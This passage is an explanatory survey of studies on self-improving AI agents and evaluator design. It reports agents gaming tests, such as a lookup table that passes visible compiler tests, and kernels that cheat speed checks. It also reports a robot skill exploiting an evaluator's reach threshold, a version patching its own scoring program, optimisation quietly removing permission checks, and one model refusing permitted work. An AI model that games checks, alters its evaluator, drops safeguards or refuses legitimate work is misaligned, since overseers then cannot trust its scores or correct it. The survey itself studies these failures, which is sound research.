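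On the full Polyglot benchmark, the new system improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to its predecessor's. The difference was clearer outside programming, for example in predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper. On separate test papers, the original Darwin Gödel Machine scored 0%, a version that people had adapted to the task scored 59%, and the new system scored 71%. The gap between 59% and 71% wasn't statistically significant, so the new system may only have matched what people could do by hand. The low starting scores also exaggerate the gains, because the first agent scored 0% mainly by giving answers in the wrong format.

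Some of the agents' changes were useful for more than one task, such as adding a record of past scores and a memory for notes on what had worked. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues then moved agents from the paper-review and robotics tasks to grading mathematical proofs. The part that modifies agents raised the grading score by 62 points within 50 rounds, even without the part that solves tasks, while the first agent's modifying part typically produced no gain. After 200 rounds, a run that started from transferred agents reached 64% and one that started from scratch reached 61%, again not a significant difference. The transferred agents had an early advantage, but there is little sign that they could reach higher scores.

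An agent's notes from the paper-review task also show that a single score can hide a bias toward rejection. One version had the best accuracy so far, 63%, but rejected 62% of the papers that conferences had accepted. A later version was much more balanced, but it ranks lower on accuracy, at 61%.

The main experiments still used a fixed test and a fixed rule for choosing parents. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues left these alone partly for safety, and report only preliminary results with an editable rule for choosing parents. (The Red Queen Gödel Machine goes further and revises the evaluator.)

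### A research agent that scored higher and cheated less

A higher score doesn't reveal what else has changed in a line of agents. Weco AI, a company that develops AI research agents, looked at one such side effect. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, describe AIDE², a system in which one agent repeatedly rewrites another:

1. The rewriting agent reads the earlier versions and their grades, and proposes a change to the code of the best version so far.
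2. The new version works on a fixed set of AI research tasks, such as training a model to do well on some measure. It has a fixed budget in dollars for each task, gets a public score for every attempt, and finally submits one solution.
3. A private test scores that solution on data that the new version has never seen.
4. If the average private score is the highest so far, the new version becomes the one that the next round edits.

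With T tasks and private scores r₁ to r_T, the grade that decides is simply

**g = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T)/T**

In the actual run, the system averaged several attempts at each task. Because the budget is fixed, a version can't raise its grade by spending more money.

The run lasted eight days and produced 99 proposals, of which seven became the new best version. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 scored by a research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. Two further runs accepted two and four proposals, respectively.

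The private scores were hidden from the version being tested but not from the rewriting agent, which read the grade after every round. Over 99 proposals it could have learned to write changes that suit those particular tasks. Results on outside tasks are therefore better evidence:

| Test | Starting agent | Version 47 | Version 85 (final) | Human-designed agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contests (contest rating) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
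| Machine-learning competitions (average percentile) | 67.8 | 73.0 | 72.2 | 70.8 |
| Research code (average improvement) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Weather model (gain in forecast skill) | 0.26 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| Reward hacking (share of cases, lower is better) | 55% | 39% | 32% | 39% |

The last row comes from a task that was not used for selection. The agents had to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips, that were faster than a reference version. They received only the speed of each kernel when run on its own. The researchers then used the kernels to train three real models. They counted a case as reward hacking if a kernel tested as more than 2% faster on its own but crashed in real training or kept less than half of that speedup.

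There were 38 cases, each a particular kernel in a particular model, so the percentages correspond to 21, 15 and 12 cases along the lineage and 15 for the human-designed agent. The fall from 21 to 12 is large enough to take seriously, but chance could easily produce the final version's three-case lead over the human-designed agent. These results also come from a single lineage, and a lineage that was equally likely to improve or worsen over each stretch would improve twice in a row one time in four.

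Srikanth and colleagues say they haven't identified which rewrites reduced the reward hacking. The final version has several features that might have helped. One is a standing instruction to prefer robust solutions because a private test will score them. Another is a rule that penalises unusually high scores, to avoid picking a solution that was just lucky. But when the researchers replayed this rule on the outside tasks, it never changed which solution the agent chose.

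Separating the public and private scores may also have helped. A version that tunes its solutions too closely to the public score tends to do badly on private data, which lowers its grade. The grade therefore favoured solutions that still worked on new data, a quality related to honesty in kernels, although nobody selected for honest kernels.

Another rewrite changed the evaluation. On one task, the private scoring program crashed on every test case if a single case failed. The final version includes a patch that prevents this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the flaw instead of exploiting it, and the repair seems sensible. But it also means a version under evaluation could influence how its own solutions were scored, so the test was no longer fully an outside evaluator on that task. The patch may have contributed to the rise in the grade, though it can't explain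 the gains on outside benchmarks.

The word "recursive" in the title also needs qualification, because the human-designed agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, wrote all 99 proposals in the main run. To test whether an improved version would write better proposals, the researchers started again from version 47 and let it write them in three runs of 50 steps. The average final grade was 0.780, compared with 0.782 when the human-designed agent wrote the proposals, a result the researchers call inconclusive. The loop produced a better research agent, but there is no evidence yet that this agent is better at improving agents.

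### Permission checks that stopped working

In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied programs that carry out requests only when the user has permission. Language models repeatedly edited these programs to make them cheaper to run or clearer to read, and selecting for these qualities made a hidden property worse. Every edit had to respect the same full set of rules about permitted actions, and a separate record showed what each program did. A program couldn't pass by refusing everything, because it also had to complete the work it had permission for.

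The first program in each lineage checks permission on every request. Another program uses less compute by storing the answer and checking again only when the version number of the user's access token changes. This is safe at first because, under the existing rules, the version number always changes when the user's permissions change. The program passes every test.

After four generations, the researchers added a rule that permission could also depend on something elsewhere in the system, such as a grant that somebody else could withdraw without changing the token's version number. The program that did less checking would then keep acting on a permission that no longer existed. Of the 24 lineages that GPT-5.6 Sol had edited, 22 were unsafe under the new rule. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs tended to refuse permitted work instead, and Qwen3 Coder's stayed correct. All the original programs remained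 fully correct, so the unsafe lineages had lost a safeguard during the earlier generations, when no test could show that it mattered.

It then depended on the selection rule whether the failure lasted. In a second experiment, the researchers used the Darwin Gödel Machine's own code for choosing parents and keeping an archive, along with another evolutionary system, OpenEvolve. They continued 48 lineages for 60 edits in all, either with the old scores or with new scores under the changed rules:

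| Scores used for selection | Lineages with an unsafe program (original tests) | Lineages with an unsafe program (independent tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Old scores | 22 of 48 | 25 of 48 |
| Refreshed scores | 0 of 48 | 3 of 48 |

When the system used old scores, the unsafe programs kept their high rank because those scores dated from before the rules changed. Every affected archive already contained a correct program, but nothing caused the system to choose it. A fixed test is hard for a model to manipulate, but it can go out of date, and an archive of old scores then keeps ranking programs by the outdated test.

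The program that serves as a parent need not be the one that people use. In another comparison, with 72 lineages, Zhang, Wang and colleagues varied which of the two had to pass the new tests. When only the parents had to pass, 22 lineages ended with an unsafe program in use. When only the program in use had to pass, none did on the original tests, even though some parents were unsafe. A developer can therefore use a flawed version as a parent, as the Darwin Gödel Machine often does, provided that a program must pass current tests before people use it.

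Rejecting bad programs isn't always enough either, because many systems keep the current program when no new one passes, even if the current one has also failed. In 14 cases, the current program and both proposed replacements failed the tests. In all 14, keeping the current program left an unsafe version running, while returning to the original program restored safety. If a rule change makes every stored program unsafe, the system has to pause until it gets a correct one.

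With full testing, the programs in the main study ended up fully correct and still cut running costs by more than 43% on average, not counting the cost of the tests.

These experiments are small and deliberately simple. The researchers chose a new rule that would break a natural shortcut, so the 22 of 24 result isn't an estimate of how often optimisation breaks permission checks in real software. It does show that code can pass every current test and still have lost a safeguard that will matter later.

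### When the visible test picks the worse program

Even without a change of rules, a program can satisfy every visible test and still fail at its purpose. SpecBench measures how often this happens when coding agents write large programs. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, set 30 tasks, ranging from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. (All four also worked on AIDE², whose kernel test follows the same approach.)

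Each task comes with a written specification and two sets of tests. The agent can run the visible tests, which check one feature at a time. The hidden tests combine features that the specification already requires. For a database, the visible tests may check separately that it can join tables and that it can group results, while a hidden test asks it to do both in one query. The measure is

**gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed**

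Agents scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests with every model. They scored lower on the hidden tests, especially with weaker models and longer programs. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap between visible and hidden scores grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program length. Length explains only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

The clearest case involves a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a computer. An agent first wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it wrote a 2,900-line table that returned stored results for the visible test programs. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure ranked programs by their visible score, so it selected the table.

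The search procedure was AIDE, and Weco also derived AIDE²'s starting agent from it. In the compiler run, the same tests were used to guide the agent and to choose the winner. AIDE² chose by a private score, and doing so in the compiler run would have ranked the real compiler above the table.

Deliberate cheating of this kind was rare. More often, agents wrote features that worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its grouping code couldn't find columns that came from joined tables. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues call the whole difference a "reward hacking gap", but they acknowledge that the agent wasn't deliberately gaming the tests in cases like this. An agent that can write each feature but can't yet combine them would also show a gap, so the gap is a better measure of how far a visible score overstates quality than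 of the cause.

### How a property that nobody tests can change

Reward hacking fell along Weco's lineage, while permission checks became less reliable in most of GPT's lineages. In both cases, selection's effect on an untested trait depends on whether variants with more of that trait also tend to score better on the test.

Suppose four correct programs use 100, 95, 60 and 55 units of compute. The first two check permission on every request, while the last two store the result of an earlier check. If an evaluator keeps the two that use the least compute, the share that would still work after the permission rules change falls from 50% to zero, even though the evaluator never tested for this. Now suppose four research agents have grades of 0.70, 0.71, 0.75 and 0.76, and the best two earned theirs by checking their solutions on extra data. Keeping those two increases the share of agents that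 check their work, and reward hacking may fall as a result. The evaluator selects strictly and by a reasonable standard in both examples, but the untested trait goes with a worse score in the first and a better score in the second.

A trait can also spread without affecting the score. One rewrite often contains several changes, and the test accepts or rejects them together. If a rewrite deletes a warning about unsafe commands but also improves the agent's search method enough to raise its score, the deletion stays. Biologists call this hitchhiking. The rule in AIDE² that penalises unusually high scores may be a harmless example, since it remained in the code but did not change the agent's choices in the replayed runs.

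Hitchhiking is a bigger risk when every new version descends from the current best one, as in AIDE². Once a rewrite that deletes the warning is accepted, every later version lacks it until another rewrite restores it. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive still contains agents with the warning and sometimes builds new agents from them. The warning gives these agents an advantage only if the test includes a case where it matters.

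The obvious remedy, adding the missing property to the test, has had mixed results. When Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues gave agents visible tests that combined several features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9. On the compiler task it rose by 25 points, and on several others it barely changed. More tests seem to help when an agent can do the work but had no reason to, and to help much less when the work is too difficult for it.

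Adding a property to the test also removes a source of independent evidence. Weco's kernel results are informative because they were never used to accept or reject a rewrite. If the company started selecting on those 38 cases, a further fall from 32% could mean either that the agents had become more honest or that they had adapted to those cases. To tell the difference, Weco would need new cases that it hadn't used for selection.

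## Self-improvement loops whose evaluator is mistaken or revised

A test of whether a robot can reach a shelf only approximates how its arm moves, and an agent that improves by passing the test may learn to exploit the error. Revising the test could correct the error, but if AI models do the revising, the standard may shift along with the work it judges, and a rising score may only mean that the standard has become easier. In one of two 2026 experiments on these problems, only people could repair the evaluators, while in the other the system evolved its own.

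### A kitchen robot that rewrote its own skills

Wang (2026), in *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?*, had AI agents improve the software of a simulated kitchen robot, an arm on a wheeled base. The main task was to take mustard and mayonnaise from the counter and put them on the top shelf of the fridge, after moving anything already there to another shelf. This takes about fifteen steps, and the bottles start out of view. Wang later added two simpler tasks, putting an item into a cabinet and putting one into a sink, and kept a fourth task for testing only.

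Each of the 123 rounds had five steps:

1. The robot attempts the tasks with a program that calls on skills, such as finding an object, driving up to it or grasping it.
2. An evaluator with access to the true state of the simulation judges every step and gives a short diagnosis, such as "no grasp contact".
3. A proposing agent reads the diagnoses and its earlier attempts, looks at camera pictures of the failed steps, and rewrites a skill. If it decides that the robot lacks a suitable vision or planning model, it files a request, and a research agent looks for one.
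4. The new skill has to pass two gates. It must fix the recorded failure when the simulator replays it, and then it competes with the old skill on fresh scenes and on the held-out task.
5. Accepted skills go into use in the next round, and a memory keeps a record of every attempt.

The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and later on GPT-6 Astra. Only people could change the evaluators, the gates, the memory and the description of the robot's motors, so the agents had outside evaluators throughout. Wang's rules barred people from writing any skills.

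The agents made 847 proposals, and 57 changes to the skills passed the gates. Yet the robot never completed the fridge task in 486 attempts or the cabinet task in 256. It completed the sink task in 14 of 230 attempts, but in nine of those 14 an earlier step had failed. In most of the successes, the object fell into the sink by accident.

### Four ways the selection failed

The agent learned the evaluator's mistake instead of the task, which Wang calls evaluator capture. The evaluator counted a target as reachable if it lay within 0.85 metres of the base of the arm. The driving skill learned to park the robot at that limit, with 276 recorded successes at distances between 0.849 and 0.850 metres, and the grasps that followed couldn't reach the target. The description of the robot also left out the torso lift that would have brought the top shelf within reach, and it understated the speed of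 the robot's base by a factor of about 23. Wang doesn't regard this as deliberate cheating, because the agent worked from the information it had.

The gates also did not reliably distinguish better skills from worse ones. The replay gate required a new skill to fix 60% of the recorded cases of a failure, but most failures had only one or two recorded cases, so a skill that fixed one of two did not pass. The gates rejected 119 proposals that had fixed at least one case.

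The fresh-scene gate could be too lenient. When the old skill already did as well as it could on the fresh scenes, the required improvement fell to zero, so a new skill could pass without winning any comparisons. In rounds 40 to 65, 22 changes passed with no wins and no losses. They made up nearly two fifths of all changes accepted in the run, and the only evidence for them came from failures that the proposing agent had already seen. The comparisons were also noisy. When the system re-ran 36 comparisons in which the old and new skills had differed, 16 no longer showed the difference.

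The evidence also stopped changing, which Wang calls an evidence fixed point. The simulator was deterministic, each task used the same four scenes, and the memory kept reusing the best task programs. From round 90 to 102, the fridge and cabinet attempts ended identically every time. The proposing agent was responding to failures it had seen more than twenty times.

Finally, the memory recorded untested ideas as failures. The agent could save a request for a new model in either of two places, but the system tested requests saved in one of them as if they were robot code. When they didn't move the robot, it recorded them as failed attempts. This happened to 88 proposals, 46 of them about finding the right part of the fridge. The agent then declined 15 times to work on a problem because its history showed that it had already filed the request.

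### What the repairs achieved

People made 113 repairs to the evaluators, gates, memory and other supporting software, about two for every accepted skill change. Some repairs clearly helped. At first, the evaluator didn't report that the bottles were out of view, so the agent kept trying to choose better among the visible objects. Once the diagnosis was correct, the agent requested a model for choosing viewpoints, found a bug in it, and built a skill for looking around. Wang writes that failures from unseen targets then disappeared, although the round-by-round record lists them in later rounds, including the last.

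People also replaced the 0.85-metre test with one based on how the robot's controller behaves, and added the torso to the description. The first improved skills for approaching and grasping objects passed the gates in rounds 62 and 63. The repaired memory distinguished ideas that had failed a test from those still waiting for one. The research agent then supplied new models regularly, but the robot never used any of the eleven that first arrived in rounds 114 to 121, because no part of the loop was responsible for connecting them to a skill.

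Late in the run, the gates counted a difference only if it appeared again in a repeat. A new grasping skill met this stricter standard in round 118, on both a fresh scene and the held-out task. The robot then failed all of its next 60 attempts at the three main tasks. Wang explains this with a formula for tasks made up of a chain of steps:

**Gain in task success = chance of reaching the step × gain in the step's reliability × chance of completing the rest**

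In the later part of the run, only 2.7% of fridge attempts got past the fourth step. Suppose a new skill makes the fifth step work 90% of the time instead of 50%, and the robot has a 10% chance of completing the remaining ten steps. The task success rate then rises by 0.027 × 0.4 × 0.1, or about one extra success in 900 attempts. A gate that tests the skill by running the task from the start can hardly detect this improvement, because so few runs reach the fifth step. Wang suggests starting some tests in the middle of the task, but hasn't tried it.

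Wang concludes that the selection side of the loop, not the proposing agent, determined what the robot learned. That seems too strong. In the last twenty rounds, three of the four fridge scenes failed because the robot's vision models could find shelves but couldn't tell which one was on top. The agent wrote about 3,000 lines of geometric rules to compensate. In 27 attempts, the rules fixed one recorded scene every time and never fixed another. A small vision-language model, which interprets pictures and text together, correctly located the top shelf in all four camera views Wang tried.

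The robot therefore never got to use the variant it needed, and better selection alone couldn't have supplied it. The lost requests probably made this worse, but the agent was mostly asking for repairs to the existing vision model. The study also covers only one run, during which the AI models, tests and tasks all changed. Wang acknowledges that it can't show whether a different agent would have succeeded.

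### Evolving the evaluator

Wang recommends letting agents propose repairs to the evaluators too, because the agents' reasons for declining a task often pointed to real bugs. The Red Queen Gödel Machine goes further and searches for better evaluators and better agents at the same time. Iacob and colleagues introduced it in June 2026 and have since tested it with newer models. It is named after the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, the idea that species have to keep adapting because their competitors do.

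The system builds on the Huxley-Gödel Machine's search through an archive of agents. Each entry in the archive contains agents that do the work, evaluators that judge it, and a meta-agent that can rewrite both. The search runs in epochs:

1. During an epoch, one evaluator stays frozen and judges the work of every agent.
2. The system also tests newer evaluators on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers that no evaluator can change.
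3. At the end of the epoch, the evaluator with the best anchor score takes over. The current one stays if there is a tie.
4. If a new evaluator takes over, the system deletes every score that depended on the old one. It scores earlier work again only when the search returns to it.

The anchor score is a deliberately low estimate of an evaluator's true accuracy. If an evaluator has judged S examples correctly and F incorrectly, its score is the fifth percentile of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution. An evaluator that gets 9 of 10 examples right scores about 0.64, while one that gets 80 of 100 right scores about 0.73, because there is much more evidence for its accuracy.

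For paper reviewers, the anchor is a set of human-written research papers with past decisions to accept or reject them. For proof graders, it is a set of proofs that people have graded. In DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the anchor contains code patches that passed or failed the benchmark's tests.

This creates two levels of selection. The anchor selects the evaluators, which help select the agents. People chose the anchor and no agent can alter it, so it evaluates the evaluators from outside. The frozen evaluator is less independent because the same meta-agents write both the evaluator and the agents it judges. In the DeepSWE run, 83% of the accepted code changes affected both the coder and the reviewer.

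### Results against fixed evaluators

The baseline uses almost the same search but keeps its evaluators fixed. In coding, it relies on the benchmark's tests alone, while the Red Queen Gödel Machine uses the tests together with an AI code reviewer. These are the best results that each search found:

| Work | Measure | Fixed evaluators | Evolving evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | Share of 28 held-out tasks solved | 75.0% | 82.1% |
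| Polyglot | Share of 166 held-out tasks solved | 69.9% | 71.7% |
| Research papers | Average share accepted by four AI reviewers | 21.8% | 40.5% |
| Mathematical proofs | Average mark out of 7 from three AI graders | 3.73 | 4.33 |

The coding results are weak evidence because the differences are small and there was only one search for each condition. The difference is 23 solved tasks against 21 on DeepSWE, and 119 against 116 on Polyglot.

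The gain in paper writing is much larger. If we exclude the reviewer that the system itself evolved, the average acceptance rate of the other three still rises from about 26% to 44%. The best writer came from a search about five times as expensive as the baseline's, but another writer reached 38.8% at nearly the baseline's cost. All four reviewers are AI models, however, so although the papers appeal more to AI reviewers, they may not contain better research.

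In proof writing, the system did no better than the baseline until it had used more computing. One of its agents got the highest average mark, but that lead depended on the grader that had evolved alongside it. This grader gave full marks to 60% of the agent's proofs, while the other two graders gave full marks to 40% and 45%. All three graders gave full marks to 55% of the proofs from a human-designed prover. With only 20 problems, the difference could be chance, or the evolved grader might be right about proofs that the others undervalued. But without its marks, the agent's average falls to 4.03, about the same as the human-designed prover's 4.08.

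### What the anchor covers

If developers keep an evaluator fixed, agents may exploit it or reach its maximum score, after which it can't tell them apart. If they revise it, it may drift along with the agents. When Iacob and colleagues kept a paper reviewer fixed, it ended up accepting all 75 of the writer's validation papers, although people had accepted only half the papers in the anchor dataset. With the full system, the reviewer's accuracy on the anchor dataset rose from about 78% to 95%, but it still accepted about 90% of the writer's papers.

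The anchor limits drift only on the examples it contains. If the system compares evaluators on all of those examples, each replacement must be more accurate on them than its predecessor. If it only estimates their accuracy, and each estimate is off by at most η, a replacement can be less accurate than its predecessor by at most 2η. A replacement can still be worse on work that differs from the examples. For instance, a new reviewer might judge 85% of human-written papers correctly, up from 80%, but only 50% of AI-written papers, down from 60%. If the anchor contains only human-written papers, the system would adopt this reviewer, even though it has to judge AI-written papers during the search.

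The DeepSWE run shows how large this gap can be. The system promoted a series of code reviewers with higher anchor scores, but all except the last accepted at least 82% of the patches that failed their tests. Iacob and colleagues conclude that these reviewers gave the search almost no signal. The search had already produced its best coder before the last reviewer took over, so the coder's lead over the baseline is very unlikely to come from the reviewers' verdicts. It might come from edits to code that the coder and reviewer share, or from luck on two tasks.

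An anchor can also miss a bias that affects only new kinds of work. The baseline's paper reviewer accepted 64% to 86% of the AI-written papers in the final comparison, but only 45% of human-written ones. To counter this, Iacob and colleagues collected the AI-written papers that each reviewer had accepted before it was replaced, and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted about 30% of AI-written papers and 32% of human-written ones. But it was only 80% accurate on human-written papers, while an earlier reviewer from the same search was 84% accurate. No human judged the AI-written papers, so the similar acceptance rates don't show that the reviewer judges them correctly.

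This method can only make reviewers stricter, because it never uses good work that the old reviewer wrongly rejected. It may also penalise reviewers for accepting good work. On DeepSWE, one replaced reviewer had accepted about 185 patches, and about 162 of them had passed their tests. If all 185 went into the collection, as the description of the method implies, its successors were rewarded for rejecting a set of patches that were, in most cases, correct. This might help explain why the last reviewer accepted only 35% of the patches that passed.

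Much of the problem therefore becomes choosing the anchor's examples. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators can drift if the anchor is weak or biased, and that a good anchor limits them to what it measures. Developers could add the agents' recent work to the anchor, but someone would have to determine the correct verdicts independently, which is easy for code with good tests but takes a lot of work for research papers.

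### Scoring the same work with both evaluators

Gong and colleagues distinguish evaluator drift, a change in the criteria, from selection distortion, which a fixed but biased evaluator can also cause. The robot's 0.85-metre test is an example of distortion without drift. When an evaluator does change, a rising score can come from better work, a more lenient evaluator or both. To separate these, a developer can have the old and new evaluators score the same work. Here is an invented example:

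| | Old evaluator accepts | New evaluator accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier agent's work | 60% | 75% |
| Later agent's work | 62% | 78% |

The earlier agent scored 60% under the old evaluator, and the later agent scored 78% under the new one. According to the full table, only two or three points of that difference come from the change of agent, and the rest comes from the change of evaluator.

Iacob and colleagues made a similar comparison with 337 patches that both the last DeepSWE reviewer and an earlier one had judged. The earlier reviewers accepted 89% of the patches that passed their tests and 85% of those that failed, a 4-point difference. The last reviewer accepted 47% and 19%, a 28-point difference. It was therefore much better at telling good patches from bad ones, though it rejected more than half of the good ones.

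Wang proposes the same kind of check for the robot's evaluators and gates. Before accepting a change to one of them, the system would apply the changed version to all recorded attempts and show which past decisions would change, and why. This could have exposed the gate that required no improvement, because a rule requiring at least one win would have reversed 22 decisions. Rescoring shows only that two evaluators disagree, but to find out which is right, a developer needs evidence that neither produced, such as a test result or a human judgement. Gong and colleagues warn that revising an evaluator using work it previously selected may reinforce its blind spots.

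### What studies of self-improvement leave unmeasured

Claims that a system improves itself often rest on less evidence than these two studies provide. Chen and colleagues examined 114 studies found by searching for the phrase "recursive self-improvement" and close variants, up to October 2026. Of the 90 that described their own systems this way, 60% tested the result on tasks not used for selection. Only 22% ran the whole loop at least twice and tested the results. These shares may be too high, because an AI assistant did much of the classification. In a random sample that a person also checked, the shares were 45% and 14%.

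Separate test tasks are important because a loop can appear to improve when no new version is better. Suppose a loop tries 99 new versions, none better than the original, and keeps each one that scores higher than the current best. Chen and colleagues calculate that if the errors in the scores are independent, the loop will accept about four versions on average and report a gain of about 2.5 times the typical error. On a test with 100 questions and a true accuracy of 80%, the typical error is 4 points, so luck alone would produce a gain of about 10 points. If all versions answer the same questions, their errors are usually correlated and the false gain may be smaller.

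New tasks are not enough if the final judge shares the biases of the judge used in the loop, as some judges from other model families did in Zhou's self-play experiment. Chen and colleagues also point out that an anchor like the one in the Red Queen Gödel Machine makes successive evaluators comparable, but doesn't make the work they judge comparable.

Repeating the loop shows how much of a result depends on luck. The robotics study ran its loop only once. The main results of the Red Queen Gödel Machine come from one search per condition, but Iacob and colleagues repeated a smaller experiment five times per condition. Agents wrote reward functions for training a four-legged robot to walk, and the researchers then tested the agents on a jumping task. When the walking task became harder during the search, all five runs led to a robot that could jump, compared with three of five when the walking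 task stayed the same. If chance alone decided which two of the ten runs failed, both would be in the unchanged group 22% of the time.

The claim that a system has become better at improving itself is the hardest to test. Suppose any agent would raise a project's score by 0.1 at an early stage and by 0.8 at a later one. The agent working at the later stage would seem eight times as good as the earlier agent, even though the two are equally able. To compare them fairly, researchers have to give both agents the same starting system and the same budget, then test what each produces. Of the 26 studies that claimed a better improvement procedure, 23 reported some related comparison, but only four made this one.

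## AI developers that use their models to build the next ones

A large AI developer runs many improvement loops at once, with people and AI agents working at every stage. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on how much of this work their models now do. Most of these figures are self-reported, and outsiders can't check them. They are mainly about who produces the variants, and less about who can reject one.

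### Choosing what to try

People at both companies still choose the goals. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), staff decide what to research, which findings to follow up, and when to scale up, pause or release a system. OpenAI also announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

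By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday of human labour. But high-level planning made up a minimal share of what they wrote. People had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier labelled which tasks had succeeded.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar gap between doing research and directing it. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

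To test models' judgement, Anthropic picked 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a detour, and asked various models what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how each session had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. For 127 other moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. So the 64% shows that a model can avoid some human mistakes, not that it makes better choices overall.

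Agents can also outscore people on an open research problem if people define the score. Anthropic had agents look for ways a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. It measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. But the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so a nearly perfect score on the proxy was a poor guide to how useful the method would be there.

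### Code and its reviewers

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The company counts the lines it can attribute to Claude. It considers the figure conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's lines and people didn't write all the remaining lines by hand.

The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, but someone still has to decide whether to accept all that code. If an engineer who used to check 100 lines in an hour now has to check 800 in the same time, each 100 lines gets seven and a half minutes. Anthropic says that human review has become a bottleneck.

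At Anthropic, Claude now reviews proposed code changes for bugs and security flaws before the changes can merge. Anthropic estimates that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents before they reached production. Its engineers had missed those bugs, so adding the AI review makes the selection of changes stricter. The estimate is weaker evidence of how well Claude reviews code that Claude wrote, because the writer and the reviewer may overlook the same things.

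Anthropic's measure of whether Claude's code works has the same weakness. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, but a Claude model judged which attempts succeeded.

### What it means for Claude to lead

In August 2026, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from 1% in March, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The term comes from a scale by Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress. Leading a task means Claude can complete most of it from a high-level prompt while people supervise, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's Claude is building its own next version, company says* (2026). Claude collaborated on about 90% of the work, doing large parts of it under close human direction, and did no work fully autonomously.

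Claude, the system Anthropic was measuring, also produced these ratings. Vlădescu (2026), in *Inteligența artificială își face urmași*, describes how one Claude agent searched internal messages and documents and identified about 15,000 research and development activities. Another agent investigated how the work was done, and a third rated the AI's contribution on a six-level scale from no AI to full autonomy.

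Even a correct rating doesn't show how closely people supervised each task. A researcher who reads every result and discards the bad ones is still doing the selecting, even though Claude leads the work. But if the researcher approves fifty results at a glance, the selection depends mostly on which results Claude submitted.

The number of agents limits how closely people can supervise them. About 30,000 were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August, and Anthropic says it screened every action before an agent carried it out. The screening covered more than a billion decisions that month and blocked more than 21,000, or about one in 47,000. People can't have examined a billion decisions individually, so automatic systems must have done nearly all of the screening.

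### Automated alignment researchers

Models also help write and grade the data that shapes a new model's behaviour, for example in training from AI feedback. Since such data can pass on traits that no filter detects, the developer has to test the trained model as well as the data. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents take over much of this work, with tests that people had chosen.

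They selected ten faults that existing tests can measure, including deception, made-up claims, and sycophancy, which means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. For each fault, the agents tried to find a training method that would reduce it in a small open model:

1. Four agents survey the published research on the fault.
2. Five others, which run on Claude Opus 4.8, each propose a training method and write the code.
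3. Another copy of Opus 4.8 reads the code. It rejects methods that use test data or that copy answers from a stronger model.
4. The method trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics chip, and a separate evaluator scores the result.
5. The agents share their results and try again, for up to 48 hours.

Three to five tests contribute to the score. On each test, the evaluator calculates how much of the possible improvement the method achieved:

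**Share of gap closed = (score − original score)/(perfect score − original score)**

The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares (for three tests, the cube root of their product), so an agent can't win by doing well on one test and neglecting another. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two tests and none of it on the third scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 53%. The evaluator also disqualified methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

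The agents' scores rose on all ten faults. For each fault, models trained with the top-ranked methods also beat the untrained model on a test the agents never saw, and the improvement carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. The researchers then used Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through adversarial conversations, and found improvements on almost every fault. The Petri results are the best evidence in the study because the researchers hadn't used Petri to choose the methods, so picking the best of many noisy scores can't have inflated them.

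The comparison with human researchers is less convincing. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the ten faults, and on all seven the agents overtook the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average.

But the people had to submit a design without seeing any results, while the agents could learn from each attempt. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods, which biases it upwards. On three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities, so the agents had little to beat there. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, which would require letting people revise their ideas as often as the agents did.

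In a separate comparison with 30 runs of each kind, agents that started from a human idea did about as well as agents that chose their own direction. This suggests the agents didn't need people to propose a method, although people had already chosen the faults and the tests.

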